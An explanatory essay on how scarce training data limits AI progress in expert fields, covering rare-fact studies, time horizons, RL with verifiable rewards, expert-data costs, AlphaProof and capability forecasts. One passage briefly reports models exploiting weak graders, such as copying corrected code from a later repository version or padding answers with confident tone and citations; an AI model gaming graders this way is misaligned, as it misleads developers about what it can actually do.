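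When the model could read a relevant paragraph, it no longer did worse on rare facts. A fact written down only once can therefore still be useful if the model can find it. But looking up a fact does not teach a skill, and many expert fields lack written descriptions of the skills they require.

Image models show a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images and tested 34 models that recognise or generate pictures. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the count of a concept went up tenfold:

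$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n,$$

where n is the number of training images showing the concept. The pattern persisted after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial images.

Udandarao and colleagues call this an exponential need for data, which is right for a developer who wants near-perfect performance. The same formula is more encouraging for a data-poor field, because going from 10 examples to 100 raises the score as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, but takes only 90 new examples instead of 90,000.

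Researchers usually compare a model's skill across programming languages by translating the same exercises into each language. StarCoderBase, an open model from 2023, solved about 30 percent of one such set in Python, 21 percent in Julia and 12 percent in Racket, a language with much less public code. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues raised the Racket score to about 21 percent by fine-tuning the model on tens of thousands of examples that a program had translated from Python to Racket and tested. This suggests that the model lacked practice in Racket rather than the underlying programming skill. These scores are too old to measure the gap in today's models.

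### Whether newer models depend less on frequency

Larger models do better on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 image-recognition models on 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of more familiar categories. But the gap narrowed among high-capacity models, where each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

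Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested language models by asking 38 of them for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker gave each reference a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy, which they combined with a rating for relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19\right),$$

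where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two constants shows how far size can compensate for rarity. A model with ten times as many parameters does equally well on a topic with

$$10^{1.48/0.46} \approx 1{,}650$$

times fewer works.

The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, 30 times as many as DeepSeek has. (Their published constants actually give about 33 trillion.)

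This pair of topics exaggerates how much the strongest models depend on frequency. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between DeepSeek's score and the number of works was 0.02, compared with a median of 0.55 for all the models. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to DeepSeek doing well on nearly everything. The task also gets harder when a topic has fewer works, since it is easier to name ten real works when 1.2 million exist than when 32 do.

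A model can fail on a rare fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored, or encoded, if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. To count as recalled, the fact had to come up in answer to four different questions without that passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where popularity still matters:

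| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | about 83% | about 96% | 12.5 points |

Scale has therefore nearly closed the gap in storage, and letting the model reason before it answers closes almost half of the gap in recall. But page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how often it appears in training data. Even the obscure facts in this test have encyclopedia entries, whereas a laboratory's unwritten tricks don't appear in training data at all.

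Other recent work still finds a clear effect of frequency, mostly in older models. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frequency predicts factual accuracy in every model it tested whose training data is public, including Pythia-12B. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also says this effect persists as models grow, but it cites studies from 2023 and 2024 for this. The effect has weakened for moderately rare facts but remains strong for very rare ones. All of the evidence on newer language models concerns facts, so it doesn't show whether these models also need fewer examples to learn a rare skill.

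### Where time horizons are short

For a comparison of whole kinds of work, the best source is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, the chance of success on a task of length t is

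$$p(t) = \sigma\left(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right),$$

where h is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical β of 0.6, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

METR estimated time horizons from published results on nine benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models in early 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

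Computer use was short of data, since the web has far more text about software than recordings of people using it. Models also had trouble controlling the mouse. OSWorld, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicking can't explain all the failures.

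Progress since then has been fast. People take a median of 112 seconds on OSWorld's tasks and complete about 73 percent of them. When Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* appeared, the best systems completed a little over 40 percent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. Developers can copy a virtual computer thousands of times and often check the result automatically, which probably helped them close the gap.

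Driving is the opposite case. Tesla's customers have driven for 330 million hours with its supervised software. At 30 tokens a second, even one camera per car would have recorded 36 trillion tokens in that time, about as much as the largest published text corpora. Tesla may train on only a small part of this, but the amount of data can't be the main reason for slow progress. The data could still cover too few dangerous situations, which are rare and all different. Other likely causes are the car's small computer and the need for very high reliability. METR had to use a different method for Tesla, so the growth rates aren't strictly comparable.

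Poor vision alone doesn't explain why models are weak in some domains either. METR found that models could answer well over half of the questions about hour-long videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7 percent on videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. But answering a question about a video doesn't require acting precisely or recovering from a mistake a second later.

Robot manipulation both lacks data and requires physical control, so its slow progress doesn't show which matters more. Driving is the closest example of a physical skill with plentiful data, and programming in rare languages is the closest example of a digital skill with scarce data. Progress has been slow in driving, while gains in rare languages have come easily. This suggests that being able to practice easily and check results quickly matters at least as much as the amount of data, though two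 cases can't settle the question.

METR's comparison also leaves out most expert work. METR notes that management and nursing are two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, yet their main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so models can more easily improve on them through reinforcement learning. Fields where checking the work is slow or expensive are therefore missing from the evidence.

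METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor can do in eight hours than to what an experienced employee can do in that time. Much of that difference comes from knowledge of a particular workplace, which public data rarely covers.

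### Small datasets that were enough

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is a well-known success with scarce data. In 2020 DeepMind had about 170,000 experimentally determined structures to train it on, and determining a single structure could take a laboratory months or years. In a blind contest that year, many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

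Few protein structures were known, but AlphaFold 2 could also use huge databases of protein sequences without known structures. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across species gives clues about its shape. DeepMind also built facts about geometry into the network, so it didn't have to learn from examples that a protein keeps its shape when rotated. Finally, DeepMind added about 350,000 of the system's own predictions to the training data.

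Protein structure prediction was also unusually well organised. Researchers had shared structures in a common format since 1971, and regular blind contests showed which methods worked. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues retrained an open copy of AlphaFold 2 on about 10,000 protein chains, under a tenth of the usual number, and it reached nearly the same accuracy early in training.

Machine learning has also succeeded on small tables of data, such as a list of a few hundred patients with their test results and whether each recovered. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer called TabPFN on roughly 100 million artificial tables that a program filled using randomly chosen relationships between the columns. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the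 rest, without further training. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

Both systems needed few examples of the target task because they had a large supply of closely related data. TabPFN's artificial tables work because many real tables follow fairly simple patterns that a program can imitate. Research on how human cells respond to drugs has no equivalent of the protein sequence databases, and nobody can yet generate realistic responses for millions of invented drugs. Internet video might supply related data for robots, since it shows people handling almost every kind of object, but it doesn't record how hard they grip.

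## Supplying the missing data with experts, verifiers and simulators

A developer who can't find examples of a skill can pay experts to produce them, or have a model attempt tasks and keep the attempts that succeed. Most large developers do both. For the second method, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores each attempt.

### How checked attempts become training data

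In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel calls this training a kind of synthetic data generation, because the developer spends computation to find good answers and then trains the model to produce them. One round goes like this:

1. The model makes many attempts at the same task, say 64. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
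3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely, and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.

In GRPO, the common algorithm mentioned earlier, attempt i counts in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where r_i is its reward, r̄ the average reward of the group and s the standard deviation. If 3 of the 64 attempts pass, each success counts +4.5 and each failure −0.22. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

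The model must therefore already succeed sometimes. With a success rate of p, the chance that k attempts include at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 0.1 percent of attempts has only a 6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, so the developer wastes nearly all the computation. If expert demonstrations first raise the success rate to 5 percent, that chance rises to 96 percent. The demonstrations only need to make the model good enough to keep improving through practice.

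Developers choose tasks with this in mind. In January 2026, Epoch AI published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people who build or buy training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3 percent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model can't yet solve, since it may learn to solve them later, and dropping tasks once it succeeds in about 70 percent of attempts. But a task with no successes may also be impossible, and the developer can't be sure it is solvable until another expert solves it without seeing the answer.

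### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. The average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.29 bits at 5 percent and about 0.08 bits at 1 percent.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning (RL) with pretraining. He estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits of information from each token for most of pretraining. In RL, a long reasoning attempt runs to more than 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at a long software task perhaps to a million, but each attempt yields only a single pass or fail. He concludes that RL reduces the information available per hour of computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

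These are upper limits, and Ord acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which rarely matters. A checker can also award partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail.

Beren Millidge at first agreed with this reasoning but was puzzled by how quickly reinforcement learning works. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he notes that it often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. His tentative explanation is that the few bits it provides all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. As evidence, he says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well, even though the model then learns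 from every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself and learns little from predicting them. The only new information is which attempts passed.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that training a small set of added weights works as well for reinforcement learning as training the whole model, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes small, targeted changes.

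Ord and Millidge disagree less than their titles suggest. Millidge accepts that a model could never learn a language from scratch from so few bits. He thinks this is why developers now put so much work into mid-training, a stage of further pretraining on material that resembles the target tasks. Data-poor fields have little of this material, so someone has to write it.

### The trade in expert data

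Companies that sell training data used to rely on large crowds of low-paid workers. Forethought describes a shift towards credentialed experts, and mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe suppliers that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers.

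*Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, a newsletter post by gadallon, lists some of the hourly rates advertised by Mercor, one of these suppliers: $200 for physicians completing a research survey, $150 for finance experts, and $60 to $80 for biologists with laboratory experience. The investment research site Sacra puts Mercor's average pay at over $85 an hour and its payments to contractors at over $2 million a day. That comes to roughly 23,500 hours of expert work daily. Contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what customers pay, so an average hour costs the developer about $120 to $140.

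Some of that time goes into demonstrations. The model learns to imitate them, so they are useful even when nobody can build a reliable checker. Barber and Denain's interviewees say fine-tuning needs only one good solution to a task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts of varying quality.

Experts also write rubrics, which are checklists for grading open-ended work. For example, a lawyer writing a rubric for a memo on a company merger might assign three points for finding the clause that lets a lender demand early repayment, two for explaining its effect and none for a general warning about risk. A language model can then use the rubric to grade thousands of answers.

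The most elaborate product is a practice environment, which combines software that a model can operate with tasks and graders. It may be a copy of a code repository with a bug to fix, or an imitation of Excel in which the model has to build a table of revenue by region. The grader runs the repository's tests or compares the table with a correct one. One imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

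Barber and Denain give prices for the software and the tasks. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost of then training on a task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
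| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation to train on one task | $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that buying cheap tasks wastes money. Its $15 figure is also an assumption, and a developer with its own chips may pay less. Still, at these prices the computation can easily cost more than the task.

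Expert data has also not become the largest expense overall. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The interviewees found quality harder to buy than quantity. Models exploit weak graders, for example by finding the corrected code in a later version of the repository. Many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Contractors may secretly have a language model do their work, and the developer then pays an expert's fee for text it could have generated itself. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was the main limit on growth.

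### How AlphaProof made up for a shortage of proofs

Formal mathematics shows what this kind of training can do under nearly ideal conditions. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. People build Lean proofs from tactics, short commands that simplify a goal or split it into parts. Writing proofs this way takes a lot of work, so there are far fewer of them than there are proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

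Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind trained a system called AlphaProof despite this shortage:

1. They pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Each example paired the state of a proof with the tactic a person used next.
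3. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. It searched through possible sequences of tactics, Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the attempts that succeeded.

The third step worked even though the translations contained errors. A mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving, so the errors didn't corrupt the reward. In most fields they would, because a badly written problem comes with a wrong reference answer.

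For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying the original again. The table shows its success rates on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and on past problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. The computation figures are averages per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

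| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The strongest earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3 percent of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts translated them into Lean by hand. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

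AlphaProof needed few human proofs but an enormous number of its own attempts. The main training run took about 80,000 chip-days, or the equivalent of 4,000 chips running for 20 days. DeepMind made up for the shortage of Lean proofs with computation, not with an especially sample-efficient learner. Results also varied by subject. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3 percent of those in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues add that all these problems use a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

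Later systems work on research mathematics. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems written in Lean. The amount of formal mathematics is also growing. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned seven theorems from two research papers into about 27,000 lines of verified Lean, and *Lean Pool* (2026) presents an AI-maintained archive with more than 200 imported projects. A field that starts with few records can therefore gain many more if machines can generate and check them.

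An exact checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Two of the eight targets in *h1* had faulty statements, which the team had to correct before proving them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of 68 open conjectures, carries the same risk because it uses machine translation for 18 of its statements.

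### Law, medicine and laboratory work

AlphaProof had a fast and exact checker, an almost unlimited supply of problems and an environment in which mistakes did no harm. Other expert fields lack some or all of these advantages:

| | Law | Medicine | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Rare, since competent lawyers disagree | Partial, since patients recover or worsen for many reasons | Often, if the experiment works and others can repeat it |
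| Fast, cheap check | No, except for details such as citations | No, except for details such as dose calculations | No, for most experiments |
| Machine-made problems | Easy to write, but without reliable answers | Easy to write, but invented patients may be unrealistic | Easy to propose, but slow to run |
| Harmless mistakes | Only in practice cases | Only with simulated patients | Usually, apart from wasted materials |

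These are rough judgements, and parts of each job allow exact checks. A program can confirm that a court decision exists, that a dose matches the patient's weight or that a script analyses laboratory data correctly. Developers can train models on these parts much as they do on code. For the rest, they need substitutes for exact checks. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk for engineers, Brown (2026) covers several, including language models that act as judges, rubrics derived from searches, and simulated tools.

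Graders of this kind make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when the model is weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader accepts 95 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones. If half the model's answers are good, 95 percent of the accepted answers are good as well. If only 1 percent are good, then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

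of the accepted answers are good. The model could still improve if the errors were random, because a good answer would be far more likely than a bad one to earn a reward. But graders tend to make the same errors repeatedly. If one always accepts a confident tone or a long list of citations, the model will learn to supply those.

An imperfect grader can be usable, but it may force a developer to discard most of the data. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied six fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They checked mathematics with exact rules and code by running tests, but science answers were too open-ended for either, so they had a small language model compare each one with a reference answer. Because this was less reliable, they kept only science questions on which a strong model did far better than a weak one, which left 3,600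 of 31,700. This kind of grader also needs reference answers, which a field with few records may not have.

Open-ended grading can work surprisingly well for general skills. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with a neural network scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on checked mathematics problems did. This is encouraging for developers who have no exact checker, but it doesn't show that such a grader could teach a model law, because mathematical skill is unusually easy to bring out of a pretrained model. The earlier experiments with wrong or missing rewards showed this.

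Simulators have a similar limit, because a model can't learn from a simulator anything the simulator lacks. This is also true of the world models used for games. A model can use a copy of a hospital's record system to learn to find test results and order medicines. It can also practice asking questions with a language model playing a patient, but the simulated patient has no medical information beyond what was in its training. Neither kind of practice can show how a real patient would respond to an untested drug.

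### Whether training in one field helps another

If training in a field with good verifiers improved performance in every other field, law and medicine would need little data of their own. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 3,000 tasks from each of six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and simulation (predicting what a program would do without running it). They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one field at a time and then on all six together.

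Training on other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but did little for logic, simulation and table tasks unless the training included tasks of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training brings those skills out. Training on other fields also helped much less on hard mathematics and programming problems than on easy ones.

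This is bad news for data-poor fields, because those that pretraining barely covers most need help from elsewhere and got the least of it in this experiment. However, logic puzzles are a poor stand-in for nursing or law, and the base models date from 2024.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a newer model with 4 billion parameters. The model's MATH500 score rose by about 20 points whichever field it trained on, but its results on logic and puzzles depended mainly on training in those fields. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds uneven transfer, and proposes choosing training fields partly by how much training in each one improves results in the others.

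Training on several fields at once appears to do little harm. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the model trained on all 18,000 tasks matched or beat the models trained on a single field. Concentrating on difficult problems was riskier. Training on harder mathematics problems raised the score on the AIME contest from 15.8 to 21.7 percent but lowered the score on a simple programming test from 82.3 to 73.1 percent.

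The type of training can matter as well as the subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples, with a program to check each one, and then tested it on school mathematics problems. Imitating solutions barely changed its score, which went from 83 percent to 82, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88 percent. The five-point gain is small, but formatting can't explain it, because the base model already gave its answers in the right format.

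Transfer between similar kinds of work is more impressive. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an existing coding model, on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the training data was collected. The 20-point gain is less certain because that benchmark had only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five. At the usual $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million.

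All six benchmarks tested coding, so the experiment shows that models can carry habits to new coding projects, but not whether they can carry them to other professions. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) suggests considering what a task demands rather than its subject. On that view, an agent that learned to check its work before submitting code might also check a spreadsheet. Ord, by contrast, predicts that as developers do more reinforcement learning, models will improve mainly at what developers chose to train and will gain unexpected abilities elsewhere less often.

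The evidence so far suggests that what models learn transfers to similar tasks and to subjects that pretraining covered well. If that pattern holds, developers will have to buy data for many separate skills, so the cost per skill will matter.

### When a skill is worth the cost

Automating a task saves money when

$$\frac{D}{n} + r < w,$$

where D is the cost of the data and training, n the number of times people use the skill, r the cost of running the model once and w the wage for doing the task by hand.

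At the prices above, a hypothetical $50 million budget for one skill would buy 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, $24 million of computation to train on them, ten copies of complex software and about 23,000 hours of expert demonstrations. The data and training would cost $5 per use if customers used the skill 10 million times, but $10,000 per use if they used it 5,000 times.

Suppose the common task takes $60 worth of a person's time and $1 to run. Automation then costs $6, a tenth of the wage. Suppose the rare task earns a specialist $3,000 and costs $100 to run. Automation would cost $10,100, more than three times the fee. To break even over 5,000 uses, the developer would have to bring D down to

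$$5{,}000 \times (3{,}000 - 100) = \$14.5 \text{ million}.$$

A learner that needed a fifth of the tasks, computation and demonstrations would make the rare task profitable, even if the copies of software cost as much as before. Better sample efficiency therefore determines whether the rare task is profitable, but makes little difference for the common one.

Cheaper computation helps less with rare skills. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of running a model at a given capability falls rapidly. But in the example, running the model for free would save only $100 of the $10,100.

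Patel argues that this arithmetic makes inefficient training tolerable for much office work. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, because one person can work on only one project at a time, but an AI developer can spread the cost of training a model that way over billions of sessions. He cites AI companies' rapidly growing revenue as evidence that teaching models common tasks is already very valuable.

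His argument holds for common tasks, but a model's billions of sessions are spread unevenly across many skills. A model may answer a thousand questions about ordinary contracts for every one about shipping insurance, and revenue from the shipping questions alone has to cover the cost of an extra shipping dataset. Competing developers may also each pay for similar data and divide the customers between them. On the other hand, a skill that becomes cheap may attract many new users, and transfer between related skills lets them share the cost of training.

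The simple formula also omits the cost of checking the model's work and correcting its mistakes. If a lawyer spends an hour reviewing a memo she could have written in two, the model saves at most half her time. Some data also goes out of date, so a change in tax law or a new version of a program can force the developer to pay part of D again. A larger budget can't shorten some delays, such as the wait for a year-long drug trial.

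Patel accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems too far from the training data for developers to prepare for. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote. Much ordinary work also remains difficult for models. In a November 2026 test, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. A single research institute may need some of these tasks done only a few dozen times a year, far too rarely to recoup $50 million in training costs.

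## What data needs imply for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters usually extend a measured trend in AI capability. This works only if the cause of the trend continues and also operates in the field they want to forecast. If developers made much of their progress by adding data, then a trend in programming is weak evidence about progress in nursing, where nobody has comparable data to add.

### The fields behind the trend lines

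Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming, science questions and general reasoning. METR measures time horizons mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In most of these areas, a computer can easily create and score tasks, and developers can train models on similar ones.

Scarce data could give a field a lower starting point, slower growth or both, so a forecast needs to estimate each of them. For example, if models can do 16-hour software tasks and this horizon doubles every four months, they would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) in 14 months. A field that starts at 16 minutes and grows at the same rate would take 37 months. If its horizon doubled only every 20 months, as METR found for Tesla's driving software, the field would take more than 15 years.

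Few forecasts include data explicitly. According to Epoch AI's review of software progress, existing models of accelerating AI research use either research effort alone or research effort plus the computation for experiments. Millidge wanted data as a separate term, and a very simple version is easy to write down. Let S be the number of demonstrations a learner needs for a job and D the number that exist. If S halves every T_S years and D doubles every T_D years, the field has enough after

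$$t = \frac{\log_2(S/D)}{1/T_S + 1/T_D}$$

years. The table uses an invented job that needs a million demonstrations today. The 11-month column borrows Dorner's rate for matching DQN's Atari score, and the 6.4-year column the rough estimate for pretraining recipes derived earlier.

| Demonstrations available | New data | S halves every 11 months | S halves every 6.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 10 years | 70 years |
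| 500 | Doubles every year | 5.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 100,000 | None | 3.0 years | 21 years |

Neither rate comes from expert work, and the formula ignores simulators and transfer from other fields, but it shows why forecasts for data-poor fields differ so much. If algorithmic progress is slow, progress in these fields depends almost entirely on collecting records. The people who expect the fastest change think AI researchers will find a much better learner within a short time, rather than that S will fall smoothly.

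### Different forecasts from the same gap

Patel's view implies that AI will be able to do common office tasks before other types of work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says AI companies plan to handle jobs that regularly raise problems far from the training data by automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves for a later essay whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do that. He criticises both people who dismiss the idea that AI could speed up its own development and people who assume that something godlike would immediately follow.

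Millidge thinks the cost of expert data is a reason to expect slightly longer timelines to AGI. He argues that if developers have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models lack the central ability to learn that an AGI would need, and that covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

Training AI one skill at a time might still be affordable. At the hypothetical $50 million per skill from the last section, ten skills for each of 800 occupations would cost $400 billion, or about ten years of Anthropic's spending on computation at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The cost could fall if AI wrote more of the practice tasks itself, or if each new skill made the next one easier to learn. Millidge's evidence therefore supports a late AGI better than it supports slow automation, because companies could automate many jobs with models that never learn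 as people do.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI is distant because nobody knows how to close the gap in sample efficiency. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the same forum, gives the example of a model that needs 1,000 photos of bananas to recognise one. This fairly describes a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained model may need only a few photos or none.

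AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is a better example for this side. It learned from about 18 years of human games and then some 13,300 years of self-play. A person who lost to it could study its habits and adapt over a few weeks, while AlphaStar would keep playing the same way.

Byrnes agrees that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but infers that a much better one has yet to be found. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI. He bases that guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and less on sample efficiency.

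Byrnes is right that his reading of the gap doesn't contradict Bouchard's. The gap suggests that a better algorithm exists, but we can't tell from its size how long it will take to find one. Bouchard needs separate evidence that finding it is hard, and Byrnes needs separate evidence that it's easy.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that known methods such as world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks could close most of the gap in sample efficiency between deep learning and people, though usually by using more computation on each example. If so, training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the computation of the best consumer graphics card, and governments could still regulate AI by controlling access to computation. The post adds that models could automate jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people, because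 extra copies of a trained model are cheap. The argument's weak point is that nobody has yet shown a general world model that works across all the subjects a language model handles.

### Davidson's reply to the data objection

In Forethought's September 2026 essay, Tom Davidson defends the plan that Patel describes. He expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems do so faster, while the amount of hardware stays roughly constant. Automated researchers would then deploy AI across the economy.

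He defines the start of the explosion as the point when an AI company's AIs alone could make a year's worth of progress as quickly as its human researchers alone. People and AIs together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of progress and computation for the other half, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast.

Davidson considers four ways in which a shortage of data could stop this:

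| Objection | Davidson's reply | What the reply assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Each job needs millions of recorded examples | AI researchers will invent a learner that needs no more than a person does | A learner developed on digital tasks also works for real jobs |
| Training data can't keep growing exponentially | Software progress means the same capability from less computation and less data | The measured trend includes a saving in data |
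| Nobody can demonstrate skills above human level | AI can think longer, or practise on tasks with checkable answers | Making better data doesn't become much harder at each step |
| New AI techniques have no textbooks or tutorials | AI can write its own training material about them | Each new technique carries a similar extra cost |

He thinks the last two will slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Today developers can pay an expert to demonstrate a skill, but an AI that is better than every expert has to create better examples itself. An AI might also match human researchers on familiar techniques but fall behind them on techniques it has just invented. A company could either pay to produce the missing training material or avoid promising new techniques, and either choice would slow progress.

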